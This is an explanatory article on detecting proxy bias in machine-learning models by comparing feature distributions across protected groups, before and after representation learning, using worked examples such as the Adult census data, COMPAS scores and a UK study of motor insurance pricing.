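# Detecting proxy bias by comparing feature distributions across protected groups, before and after representation learning

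## What proxy bias is and what the check compares

Proxy bias is unequal treatment of a protected group that arises when a model uses information that stands in for group membership. Law or policy restricts unequal treatment based on the protected attribute S, such as race, sex or age. Lenders, insurers and public bodies build models that predict a target Y, such as whether a borrower will repay, from a set of input features X. They usually leave S out of X as a precaution. A proxy is a feature, or a set of features, that still wholly or partly reveals S.

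Proxies differ in how much they reveal about a protected characteristic. A person's date of birth determines their age, but their postcode only makes some ethnicities more likely than others. A table in *The Public Sector Equality Duty and data protection* (2024), guidance from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, lists name, surname, address, postcode and facial image as proxies for race; title and forename for sex; and date of birth for age. For credit scoring, *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) adds employment history and spending patterns to the proxies for race.

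One way to find proxies is to split the records by the protected attribute S and compare each feature's distribution across the groups, first in the raw inputs and then in the numbers a trained model computes from them.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Computer scientists call deleting S "fairness through unawareness" or "fairness through blindness". *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes how this fails when the data contain a redundant encoding of S, meaning that other columns still carry the information after S's own column is deleted. A decision-maker can then discriminate by replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is, in practice, essentially equivalent. In the paper's example, removing the fields for sex and "interested in" from a Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide that a man is gay, because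 an informal study had already found a way to predict this from the stated preferences of his male friends. A redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even when nobody knows about it.

Postcode is a common proxy for race. Redlining is the practice of denying or limiting financial services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are people of colour or poor. Dwork and colleagues classed it as a well-known form of redundant encoding. They also described a wider version in which the protected group need not be a majority of the excluded neighbourhood, as long as its share there exceeds its share of the whole population.

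A model can produce something similar with no intention on anyone's part, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let S be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The most accurate prediction available from a feature value x, once S is gone, is an average over the two groups, weighted by how likely each group is given x:

P(Y=1 | x) = P(Y=1 | x, S=1) · P(S=1 | x) + P(Y=1 | x, S=0) · P(S=0 | x)

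Suppose that in every postcode, 70% of past borrowers with S=1 repaid their loans, as did 90% of those with S=0. In a postcode where 80% of borrowers have S=1, the formula gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.74. In a postcode where 10% do, it gives 0.88. Two applicants who differ only in address therefore receive different scores, although address has no bearing on repayment in this example once S is known. Applicants with S=0 who live in the first postcode also receive the lower score.

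British motor insurers told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, that they neither collect data on ethnicity nor use it in pricing. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a research note by FCA staff (Barakov, Barrett and colleagues), examined 6.1 million policies and found that average premiums rise with the share of local residents from minority ethnic backgrounds. The average was £356 in Ipswich, where that share is 6%, and £627 in Luton, where it is 43%. The researchers had no record of policyholders' ethnicity either, so they used each postcode to look up the 2021 census figures for a neighbourhood of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Their method therefore relied on the same link between postcode and ethnicity that can make postcode a proxy in pricing.

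Most of the gap is associated with risk. After the researchers adjusted for insurers' expected claims costs, the customer's age, rural or urban location and policy details, £28 of the Luton premium remained unexplained. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because expected claims costs come from insurers' own models, which include area factors. The adjustment therefore treats whatever the postcode contributes to those costs as legitimate risk. Actual claims costs follow broadly the same pattern across areas, which supports the adjustment, but 53% of those values were missing or zero. Postcode clearly carries information about ethnicity, and prices clearly vary with it, but comparing areas cannot establish whether anyone is treated unfairly.

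According to EHRC, the Dutch tax administration used an automated risk-profiling system for income tax fraud that treated surnames ending in "-ic" and financial contributions to a mosque as indicators of possible fraud. This amounted to unlawful discrimination.

*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) provides an early measurement of how much deletion achieves. It uses the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census that records whether each of 48,842 people had an annual income above $50,000. Feng, Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of a high income, then divided the men's average probability by the women's. The ratio was about 2.39 with gender among the inputs and about 1.95 with gender deleted. Equal averages would give a ratio of 1, so deletion removed roughly a third of the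 excess over 1.

Deleting the protected attribute is sometimes enough to even out the predictions. Another of the paper's datasets covered 205,835 users of PPDai, a Chinese micro-credit platform, and the task was to predict default. Once gender was removed, the model's scores were about as even between men and women as the paper's own debiasing method could make them, yet the remaining features still had different distributions in the two groups. In auditors' terms, those features had proxy capacity (they revealed gender) but there was little proxy use (the output hardly depended on them to a group's disadvantage).

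Some information about S usually remains after S is deleted, which is enough to make a check worthwhile. A stronger claim about redundant encoding is that models can infer race with near certainty as the number of features grows. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings*, a study based on the health records of more than 7.7 million patients, describes this claim as widely noted in theory but supported by little empirical evidence.

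An organisation cannot simply delete the proxies too. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* points out that analysts cannot always anticipate how a model will approximate S, and that several features that each predict S only weakly may predict it accurately together. Sharma (2026) also notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that predictive performance falls when practitioners remove features flagged as proxies. An auditor therefore needs to know which features differ between groups, and by how much.

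### Marginal, joint and conditional distributions

A distribution records how often each value of a feature occurs. In an invented example, ten loan applicants each have two features: the part of town where they live and their type of employment contract.

| Applicant | S | Postcode | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | North | Permanent |
| 2 | 1 | North | Permanent |
| 3 | 1 | North | Temporary |
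| 4 | 1 | South | Temporary |
| 5 | 0 | North | Permanent |
| 6 | 0 | North | Temporary |
| 7 | 0 | South | Permanent |
| 8 | 0 | South | Permanent |
| 9 | 0 | South | Temporary |
| 10 | 0 | South | Temporary |

The marginal distribution describes one feature, regardless of the others. Five of the ten applicants live in the North, so the marginal distribution of postcode is half North and half South. The marginal distribution of contract is also half and half.

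The joint distribution gives the share of people with each combination of feature values. Three applicants are northern with a permanent contract, two are northern with a temporary one, two are southern with a permanent one, and three are southern with a temporary one. The marginals don't determine these counts, because five northerners all on permanent contracts and five southerners all on temporary ones would produce the same marginals.

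The conditional distribution of a feature is its distribution among people who share a value of S, or who fall in the same range of values if S is something like age. Three of the four applicants with S=1 live in the North (75%), compared with two of the six with S=0 (about 33%), so postcode separates the groups to some extent. Contract type by itself does not, because the figures are two out of four and three out of six, or 50% in both groups.

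Each of those percentages is a marginal within its group, since it leaves the other feature out of account. Comparing such marginals across groups is the single-feature check. (With ten people a gap of this size could easily be chance; a real audit needs far more records.)

The order of conditioning matters. P(North | S=1) is 75%, but P(S=1 | North), the share of northerners who belong to the group, is 60%. The second figure depends on the group's base rate, its 40% share of the whole sample.

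### Representations and demographic parity

In many models, an encoder first turns each person's features into a vector of numbers, and the rest of the model predicts Y from that vector. The vector is the learned representation, Z, and each number in it is a coordinate. In the simplest design that Feng and colleagues tried, each coordinate is a weighted sum of the input features, with weights learned in training. Encoders with more layers combine features in ways that are much harder to interpret.

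This is why an auditor looks at Z as well as X. A reviewer who sees an input column named "postcode" knows to be suspicious, but the coordinates of Z have no names. Suppose an encoder produces a coordinate equal to 1 for northern applicants with a permanent contract and 0 for everyone else. Only a comparison of the two groups would show that, in the table above, this coordinate equals 1 for two of the four people with S=1 (50%) and one of the six with S=0 (17%).

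Some encoders are meant to prevent such differences. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) defines fair representation learning as transforming data to remove information about protected attributes while keeping as much task-relevant information as possible. The comparison tests whether this kind of training worked, and for an ordinary encoder it shows how the model has transformed the proxies in its inputs.

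The usual target is demographic parity, the condition that a model's outputs are distributed alike in every protected group. Dwork and colleagues call it statistical parity. For a yes-or-no output Ŷ it reads

P(Ŷ=1 | S=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=1)

so that, for example, a lender approves the same share of each group. The link to representations is direct. If the whole vector Z has the same joint distribution in both groups, then so does anything computed from Z alone, and demographic parity follows whatever model comes after the encoder.

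Demographic parity is a contested standard. Kilbertus (2021) reviews two objections to it in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*. The first is that it is too weak, because an employer could satisfy it by interviewing the best-qualified tenth of one group and the least-qualified tenth of another. It can also be too strong, because it forbids differences that may have an acceptable explanation. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower admission rate overall but had applied more often to the more competitive departments, and did slightly better than men within departments. Kilbertus adds that the choice of department may itself reflect hostility towards women or a lack of role models. An auditor who finds unequal distributions similarly has to explain the difference.

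### The three steps

1. Split the records by S. The auditor needs S for this even when the model must not use it. An organisation that does not hold S has to collect or estimate it, as the FCA's researchers did from census areas.
2. Compare the distribution of each input feature across the groups, one feature at a time.
3. Run the same people through the encoder and compare the distribution of each coordinate of Z across the same groups.

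A feature that differs between groups at step 2 is a possible proxy, but this difference doesn't show whether the model relies on the feature. Step 3 provides some of the missing evidence. If coordinates of Z also differ, information about S has passed through the encoder and is available for the prediction. If some inputs differed but no coordinate does, the encoder may have discarded the information, or it may have spread it across several coordinates so that checking each one separately misses it.

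In the reverse pattern, every input feature matches across groups but a coordinate of the learned representation does not. This suggests that the encoder has combined features that reveal nothing individually into a quantity that separates the groups. Sharma, following earlier work, calls a set of features that are jointly linked to S a complex proxy, and a single feature linked to S a simple proxy.

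When the marginal distributions match at both steps, the auditor has found no simple proxy and no single coordinate that reveals S. The groups may still differ in how their features or coordinates are related, because matching marginals do not imply matching joint distributions.

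## Comparing each input feature across protected groups

### Forming the groups

When S is categorical, its recorded categories are the groups, and their sizes can differ enormously. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, 2026) analyses 103,481 mortgage applications from the Chicago area, of which 73,799 came from White applicants and 171 from Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Merging small categories into an "other" group makes the figures steadier, but differences in opposite directions then cancel out. It is usually better to keep the categories separate and treat results for the smallest with caution. An auditor can also combine two attributes to form groups such as Black women, though this makes each group smaller.

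A continuous S, such as exact age or the share of a neighbourhood's residents who belong to an ethnic minority, has no ready-made groups. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, point out that each value occurs at most once in the data, and one record is not enough to estimate a distribution. The usual remedy is to sort the records by S and cut them at quantiles into equal-sized bins, which serve as the groups. With four bins, the boundaries are the values below which 25%, 50% and 75% of the records fall. People with the same value must go in the same bin, so ages in whole years produce bins of slightly unequal size.

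Customary bands are often much less equal in size. FairLens' *COMPAS Recidivism* is a worked example for a Python library that measures bias in datasets. It covers 6,172 people whom a commercial tool, COMPAS, had scored for risk of reoffending. The dataset's age bands contain 1,347 people under 25, 3,532 between 25 and 45, and 1,293 over 45. Comparing these bands would miss any difference between 26-year-olds and 44-year-olds, because both are in the middle band.

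Too few bins can hide a relationship completely. Suppose that 40% of applicants in the youngest and oldest quarters work part-time, compared with 10% in each of the two middle quarters. Splitting applicants at the median age gives 25% in both halves, so part-time work looks unrelated to age. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of research on face images that sorts skin tones into "lighter" and "darker". Groups this coarse can understate discrimination because they hide differences in how people within each group fare.

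With too many bins, chance differences outweigh real ones. Suppose that among 1,000 applicants, 25% work part-time at every age. In four age bins of 250 people, the observed share typically differs from 25% by about 3 percentage points. In 100 bins of ten people, it differs by about 14. These errors don't cancel when the auditor averages over bins, because a distance between distributions is never negative, so the average suggests a link with age that does not exist. In simulations by Kong and colleagues, the bias of a binned estimate grew with the number of bins.

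The right number of bins depends on the dataset. A sensible routine is to choose the number before looking at results, keep at least a few hundred people in each bin, and repeat the comparison with a different number of bins. A difference that appears with ten bins but not with four may be real, as in the part-time example, and a plot of the feature against S will usually show whether it is.

Kong and colleagues avoid arbitrary cuts by smoothing, which they apply to learned representations. Applied to a single feature, their method estimates its distribution at age 40 from everybody in the data, giving more weight to people closer to 40. One common weight is exp(−(age − 40)² / 2γ²). If γ is five years, a 45-year-old counts 61% as much as a 40-year-old, and a 55-year-old about 1% as much. The auditor still has to choose γ, which involves the same compromise as choosing a bin width.

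Shilova and colleagues keep the groups but let the data determine the boundaries. For a yes-or-no outcome Y, they look for the division into groups k that maximises

Σₖ P(k) · (P(Y=1 | k) − P(Y=1))²

The squared term favours groups whose outcomes are far from the average, and the weight P(k) keeps the search from selecting only a handful of extreme cases. On two face-image datasets, the resulting groups revealed more disparity than the standard skin-tone categories, and the pattern was stable across both. An auditor could replace Y with a binary feature. But a search for the most unequal division will find some inequality even in random data, so the auditor should measure the difference again on records not used in the search.

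### The two directions of conditioning

As with postcode in the ten-applicant example, an auditor can look at P(X | S), the spread of a feature within each group, or at P(S | X), the make-up of the people who share a value. Bayes' rule connects the two through the group's base rate, π:

P(S=1 | x) = P(x | S=1) · π / P(x)

P(X | S) does not depend on how many members of the group are in the dataset, so it is better for comparing groups of different sizes and for judging how differently a decision based on the feature would treat them overall. P(S | X) measures how confidently someone who sees the feature's value could infer group membership. It depends on each group's share of the dataset, so the same feature can reveal more in one lender's pool of applicants than in another's.

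Rathod and colleagues use the second direction. They cut income into five bins of about 20,700 applicants each and compare every group's share of each bin with its share of the whole sample. The largest gap is 9.63 percentage points for race and 25.14 for sex. They take this measure from Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2025), whose *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* calls a set of bins unbiased when every gap is zero. Binned income is then independent of S, so P(X | S) is the same in every group.

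When the gaps are not zero, the two directions can give very different impressions. Black applicants make up 15.6% of the Chicago sample. If they had a gap of 9.63 points in the lowest income bin, they would make up 25.2% of that bin. In the other direction, about 32% of Black applicants would be in the lowest fifth of incomes, compared with 18% of everyone else.

A gap in P(S | X) reveals almost nothing about a very small group. Even if all 171 Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders fell into the lowest income bin, they would make up 0.8% of the people in it, a gap of 0.7 points. The largest gap for race would still be 9.63 points, even though income would have separated this group from four-fifths of the sample. Comparing P(X | S) would reveal the separation, because 100% of the group would be in a bin that holds 20% of applicants.

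### Categorical features: sex and relationship in the Adult data

A contingency table is the natural way to display a categorical feature, because it counts the people with each combination of feature value and group. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) includes one for sex and "relationship" in the Adult census data, where "relationship" records how each person is related to the householder. The first two columns below are the paper's counts, and the other columns are calculated from them.

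| Relationship | Men | Women | Share of men | Share of women | Gap (points) | Women among people with this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 19,715 | 1 | 60.4% | 0.0% | +60.4 | 0.0% |
| Not in family | 6,713 | 5,870 | 20.6% | 36.3% | −15.7 | 46.7% |
| Other relative | 817 | 689 | 2.5% | 4.3% | −1.8 | 45.8% |
| Own child | 4,205 | 3,376 | 12.9% | 20.8% | −8.0 | 44.5% |
| Unmarried | 1,197 | 3,928 | 3.7% | 24.3% | −20.6 | 76.6% |
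| Wife | 3 | 2,328 | 0.0% | 14.4% | −14.4 | 99.9% |
| All | 32,650 | 16,192 | 100% | 100% | | 33.2% |

The total variation distance condenses the gaps into one number. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) gives the standard definition: the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An event here is any set A of feature values, such as "husband" or "wife or unmarried". For a categorical feature, the definition comes to half the sum of the gaps, ignoring their signs:

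TV = max over A of |P(X in A | S=1) − P(X in A | S=0)| = ½ Σₓ |P(x | S=1) − P(x | S=0)|

The sum of the gaps is halved because it counts the difference twice. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so men's excess at some values equals their shortfall at others. In the Adult table, men have a larger share than women only at "husband", so that event alone gives the maximum, and the total variation distance is 0.604. Halving the sum of all six gaps gives the same figure.

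This distance also measures how well anyone could guess S from the feature. Suppose the rule is to guess S=1 whenever the value falls in A. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the share of each group that it classifies correctly:

½ [P(X in A | S=1) + 1 − P(X in A | S=0)] = ½ [1 + P(X in A | S=1) − P(X in A | S=0)]

The largest value of the difference on the right, over all choices of A, is the total variation distance (TV), so the best balanced accuracy is ½(1 + TV). *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) proves the equivalent result that the lowest achievable balanced error is ½(1 − TV). If a feature has the same distribution in both groups, the best balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

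For "relationship", the best balanced accuracy is ½(1 + 0.604), or about 0.80. The rule that achieves this predicts "man" for every husband and "woman" for everyone else. It correctly classifies 60.4% of the men and all but one of the women.

An auditor comparing features across groups of different sizes should use balanced accuracy rather than the share of people classified correctly, because the larger group has more influence on that share. Men are two-thirds of this sample, so guessing "man" every time would be right for 66.8% of people. The rule above is right for 73.5%, since it gets almost 40% of men wrong. Guessing "woman" only for wives and unmarried people raises the share to 77.2%, but then only 39% of women are classified correctly and balanced accuracy falls to 0.67.

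If a lender approved applicants using only one feature, the approval rates of the two groups could differ by at most the total variation distance for that feature. With a distance of 0.05 and an approval rate of 50% in the less favoured group, the other group's rate could be at most 55%. With "relationship", the difference could reach 60 percentage points. This limit does not hold if the lender combines the feature with others.

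Total variation gives little weight to rare values, even those that strongly indicate a person's group. Someone recorded as "wife" is a woman in 99.9% of cases, but only 14.4% of women have this value. If men and women had not otherwise differed on this feature, "wife" would have produced a distance of only about 0.14. The last column of the table is therefore worth reading alongside the distance.

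### Mutual information and its ceiling

Weerts and colleagues rank features by mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about S from learning X. Entropy measures the uncertainty before X is known:

H(S) = −Σₛ P(s) ln P(s)

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy that remains among people with the same value of X:

I(X; S) = H(S) − Σₓ P(x) H(S | X=x)

The Adult sample is 66.8% male and 33.2% female, so the entropy of sex is 0.635. Among husbands and wives, the entropy is almost zero because the category almost determines sex. It is 0.54 among unmarried people and 0.69 among those "not in family", which is higher than in the whole sample because this category is nearly half male and half female. The average across categories, weighted by size, is 0.364. This is about 0.27 lower than the entropy of the whole sample, consistent with the 0.271 that Weerts and colleagues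 report.

They describe mutual information as running from 0 to 1 and observe that none of their scores is close to 1. That scale is misleading for these data. Their counts give 0.271 for "relationship" only with natural logarithms, so the score is in nats (base-2 logarithms would give about 0.39 bits). A feature cannot remove more uncertainty about sex than there is, so the maximum score is the entropy of sex, 0.635 nats. "Relationship" therefore removes about 43% of that uncertainty, a much stronger link than 0.271 suggests on a scale that ends at 1.

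Dividing the other scores by the same ceiling makes them easier to read.

| Feature | Mutual information with sex (nats) | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 0.271 | 43% |
| Marital status | 0.112 | 18% |
| Occupation | 0.099 | 16% |
| Type of employer | 0.013 | 2% |
| Education | 0.005 | under 1% |
| Native country | 0.002 | under 1% |

Scores for different protected attributes have different maximums, so the auditor has to divide each score by the entropy of its protected attribute before comparing them. The highest score for race is 0.094, for native country. This is about a third of the score for "relationship" and sex, but it doesn't follow that native country reveals race a third as well as "relationship" reveals sex.

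Because mutual information is an average, it can also miss a link that holds for only part of a group. Sharma describes a yes-or-no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. Suppose the group is 10% of the sample and 5% of its members have a "yes". Anyone with a "yes" must belong to the group, but the feature removes less than 4% of the uncertainty about membership, and the total variation distance is 0.05. Weerts and colleagues give the realistic example of marital status in places where same-sex couples cannot marry. Almost all gay and lesbian people there have the status "never married", but straight people may have any status, which limits the overall score.

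### Native country and race: a link with 23 records

The same paper also examines the score for native country in more detail. All 23 people in the Adult data who were born in Laos belong to the category "Asian-Pac-Islander", so in the direction P(S | X), being born in Laos fully determines the category in these data. Laos has little effect in the other direction, P(X | S). The category also contains 429 people born in the United States, so people born in Laos make up at most 5% of it, and Laos by itself can add at most 0.05 to the distance between this category and everyone else.

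Weerts and colleagues are wary of this result because the number of people is so small. All 23 Laotian-born people in the data belong to this category, compared with only about 1% of the US-born, so the link is plainly more than a coincidence. But 23 records can't establish that it has no exceptions. If only 88% of Laotian-born residents belonged to the category, a sample of 23 would still contain no exception about one time in twenty. The link between being recorded as a husband and being male is supported by far more data, with only one woman among 19,716 recorded husbands.

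The two features are also linked to S for different reasons. "Husband" means a male spouse, so the exception is presumably a recording error. Birthplace is linked to race but does not determine it by definition. An auditor can't tell this difference from the counts alone and has to know what the columns mean.

### Numeric features

For a numeric feature such as income, an auditor can draw one histogram per group, with the same bin boundaries for each. The bars should show percentages of each group, because raw counts would make a larger group's bars taller even if the distributions were identical. Box plots, which mark the median and the middle half of each group's values, are more compact, so they suit a continuous protected attribute S divided into many groups, such as the racial make-up of communities in the Communities and Crime data. However, two separate clusters of values can produce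 the same box as one broad cluster.

Total variation requires binning the feature too. If incomes are recorded so precisely that no two people have the same value, the distance between the raw samples is 1, however similar the groups are. Two other distances avoid this problem by using the cumulative distribution Fₛ(x), the share of group s with a value of x or less.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves:

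KS = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₀(x)|

The KS distance covers only events of the form "x or less", so it cannot exceed the total variation distance. By the argument above, ½(1 + KS) is the best balanced accuracy of a rule with a single cut-off. FairLens' *Statistical Distances* reports a KS distance of 0.261 between the raw COMPAS scores of African-American and Caucasian defendants, so the best single cut-off would identify a defendant's group with a balanced accuracy of about 0.63. The same page gives 0.523 for the sum of the absolute gaps between the two distributions. Half of that is the total variation distance, about 0.26, so more complicated rules would do hardly any better than one cut-off.

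The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the area between the cumulative curves:

W = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₀(x)| dx

The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. (del Barrio and colleagues use a version that squares the movements before averaging.) The distance is in the feature's units. If women earn £2,000 less than men at every percentile, the distance is £2,000. An auditor therefore has to rescale the features, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation, before comparing the distance for income with the distance for age. FairLens calculates the distance from binned values, so its result also depends on the bin boundaries.

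Pearson's correlation coefficient is the most familiar measure and the easiest to misread. When S is either 0 or 1, it reduces to

r = √(π(1 − π)) · (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group averages and σ is the standard deviation of the feature over the whole sample. Nothing about the two distributions matters except their averages and the overall spread. The base rate matters as well. A difference between averages of one standard deviation gives a correlation of 0.5 when the groups are equally large, but only 0.17 when one of them is 3% of the sample. A single cut-off on correlation is therefore more lenient towards proxies for small groups.

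Three invented cases, each with two groups of equal size, show how far these measures can disagree.

| Case | Correlation | KS | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one group works 30 hours a week; in the other, half work 20 and half work 40 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 hours |
| One group's salaries are spread evenly over the whole thousands from £20,000 to £59,000; the other's are the same plus £1 | 0.00 | 0.025 | 1 | £1 |
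| Incomes match, except that 1% of one group have an extra £1 million | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | £10,000 |

In the first case, the averages are equal, so the correlation is zero even though working hours reveal the group perfectly. A single cut-off can separate only half of one group from the other, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.5. In the second case, the salaries look identical on any plot, but a model flexible enough to pick out exact values could identify everyone's group. In the third case, by contrast, the Wasserstein distance is large even though the feature provides almost no information about group membership for 99% of people. Total variation is the best guide to what a flexible model could recover, while Kolmogorov–Smirnov is more convenient when the feature has many distinct values and the groups differ by a simple shift.

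Auditing software often picks a measure automatically. According to FairLens' *Hidden Correlations*, the library defaults to Pearson's correlation for two numeric columns, the Kruskal–Wallis test (which compares average ranks) for a numeric and a categorical column, and Cramér's V for two categorical columns. Cramér's V measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the counts in a contingency table depart from those expected under independence. It is about 0.65 for sex and "relationship" in the Adult data.

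Such defaults are worth testing on a case with a known answer. The first example in the documentation has two men with scores of 50 and 60 and two women with scores of 80 and 90. The documentation describes this as a link between sex and score that the scan detects, but the printed output is empty. Four records are probably too few for a rank-based test, even when the groups do not overlap.

If S and the feature are both numeric, correlation needs no bins, but it measures only straight-line relationships. In the example of part-time work among the youngest and oldest applicants, the correlation with age would be about zero. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, propose the Rényi maximum correlation coefficient instead. This is the highest correlation that any transformation of each variable can produce, and it is zero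 only if the two are independent. Kong and colleagues object that it is hard to compute and that there is no known way to estimate it accurately for continuous attributes. Shilova and colleagues add that a single measure of overall dependence does not show which groups are affected. Quantile bins and a plot are often more useful for an auditor who has to explain a result.

### Comparing a group with the whole sample

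With more than two groups, the auditor has to decide what to compare each one with. Comparing every pair soon produces a long list. FairLens' *Overview* sets out a common alternative, which is to measure the distance between a feature's distribution in one group and its distribution in the entire dataset. The drawback is that the dataset includes the group. If P₁ is the distribution inside a group with base rate π, and P₀ the distribution among everyone else, the overall distribution is πP₁ + (1 − π)P₀, and therefore

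P₁ − P = (1 − π)(P₁ − P₀)

A group's distance to the whole sample equals its distance to everyone else multiplied by 1 − π, so it shrinks as the group's share π grows. This holds for total variation, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and the Wasserstein distance defined above.

Measuring a group's distance from the whole sample understates how much the group differs from everyone else, especially when the group is large. In the FairLens analysis of COMPAS scores, this distance is 0.016 for men, who are 81% of the sample, and 0.069 for women, who are 19%. Dividing each figure by the share of people outside the group gives the distance between men and women, which is 0.085 in both cases. The same correction raises the distance for African-American defendants, who are 51% of the sample, from 0.13 to 0.27. Comparing each group with everyone outside it avoids the problem.

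The correction makes almost no difference for small groups, but their distances are unreliable because they are based on so few people. The largest distance in the FairLens table is 0.49, for Native Americans, and the sample includes only 11 of them. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so the distribution of scores among 11 people will differ noticeably from that of any large sample by chance alone.

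## Deciding when a difference is large enough to flag a feature

### Significance and size

Two groups almost never have exactly the same distribution of a feature, so an auditor should flag a feature only if the difference is too large to be a plausible result of chance and large enough to matter. A significance test checks only the first condition. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 is called "significant".

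With enough records, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) simulated a pricing scheme modelled on that of the retailer Staples, which gave discounts to customers living within about 20 miles of a competitor's shop. Among 494,436 simulated customers, 6.1% of those with incomes below $50,000 paid the higher price, compared with 5.7% of those with higher incomes. The p-value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet the total variation distance between the two income groups' price distributions is under 0.005.

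The same data include 2,198 black men in New York. Among them, 4.2% of lower-income customers paid the higher price, compared with 0.8% of higher-income customers. This gap is seven times as wide as the previous one, but the group is so much smaller that the evidence against chance is much weaker, with a p-value of about 8 in 100,000. Ranking differences by p-value would put the trivial earlier gap first. Tramèr and colleagues' software uses p-values only to discard differences that may be due to chance. It ranks the rest by size, using the lower end of each confidence interval.

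A more direct method is to test against a tolerance instead of against zero. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, ask the auditor to fix the largest acceptable difference, ε₀, in advance. The hypotheses are then

H₀: 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀  against  H₁: ε > ε₀

where ε is the true difference in the direction that harms the group. The auditor calculates a lower confidence bound for ε and flags the difference if the bound is above ε₀. A bound between zero and ε₀ means that a difference exists but may be tolerable. If the bound is zero, the data have not established any difference in that direction.

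Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and 30% of one group work part-time compared with 22% of the other. With 1,000 people in each group, the lower 95% bound for the 8-point gap is about 4.8 points, so the auditor can't say that the gap exceeds the tolerance. With 4,000 in each group, the bound is about 6.4 points, so the auditor flags the feature.

Tang and colleagues developed their method for differences in a model's predictions, but it can also be applied to features. It strictly limits false flags. In large samples, it flags a difference exactly at the tolerance 5% of the time and almost never flags a smaller one, but it also usually misses differences slightly above the tolerance. The paper recommends this strict standard for certifying a violation, and more sensitive tests for early screening, where a missed problem is worse than a false alarm. A proxy check is normally closer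 to screening, since a flag leads to a review. It therefore makes sense to flag features based on the observed difference and to keep the lower bound for decisions that someone may have to defend, such as removing a feature.

No statistical method can determine how large a difference to tolerate. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work in or around US financial services, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. A former regulator described lenders' green, yellow and red lists of variables. Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and models may not use red ones. Reviewers look for variables that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", but the interviews revealed no agreed figure for "highly". One lawyer said regulators had given "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on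 discrimination testing more broadly.

### Bin size and extreme shares

An auditor can look for a proxy by cutting a numeric feature into bins and finding the bin where a protected group makes up the largest share of people. That share is the most likely to be inflated by chance, because it is the highest of many noisy estimates.

With smaller bins, chance alone pushes the highest group share in any bin further above the base rate. Suppose 20% of 10,000 people belong to the group, and the feature is unrelated to membership. The highest share is typically about 22% with ten bins of 1,000 people, and about 30% with 100 bins of 100. With 1,000 bins of ten, at least one bin will almost certainly contain six or more members, a share of at least 60%. Sharma notes that a single bin holding everyone always gives the base rate, while bins of one person each always give a highest share of 100%.

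Large bins have the opposite problem, since they dilute small clusters of group members. A bin of the right size can also miss a cluster if its boundaries fall in the wrong place. Suppose group members make up 83% of 1,000 people with neighbouring values and 13% of everyone else. A bin that covers exactly these 1,000 people has a share of 83%. If a boundary splits them in half, the two 1,000-person bins on either side each have a share of only 48%.

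To avoid this, Sharma suggests sorting the records by the feature and examining a rolling window of, say, 1,000 consecutive people. This makes almost as many overlapping comparisons as there are records, so it needs a stronger correction for chance. Another remedy, which needs far fewer comparisons, is to repeat the check once with every bin boundary moved by half a bin. In the example, the pocket would then fill at least three-quarters of some bin, and that bin's share would be about 65% or more.

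With a categorical feature, the auditor can't choose the bins, and some values will be rare. For each value, a confidence interval shows how far to trust the share of people who belong to the protected group. Sharma calculates a lower bound using the Jeffreys prior. If s of the n people with a value belong to the group, the bound is the 5th percentile of Beta(s + ½, n − s + ½). In the Adult census data, 25 of the 30 people born in Thailand belong to the "Asian-Pac-Islander" category, a share of 83% with a lower bound of 70%. For the 295 people born in the Philippines, the share is 95% and the bound is 92%.

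Sharma also leaves out values with fewer than 30 records. This excludes people born in Cambodia (28 records) and Laos (23), although the lower bounds for both were high enough to pass the test described below. The bound already allows for small numbers of records, so reporting such values separately would be more informative than dropping them.

### Many comparisons at once

An audit of 12 features with ten bins each, repeated for five protected groups, involves 600 comparisons. Even if no feature were linked to any group, about 30 of these comparisons would be significant at the 5% level. Weerts and colleagues warn that the number of comparisons grows exponentially once an auditor considers combinations of features and subgroups within protected groups.

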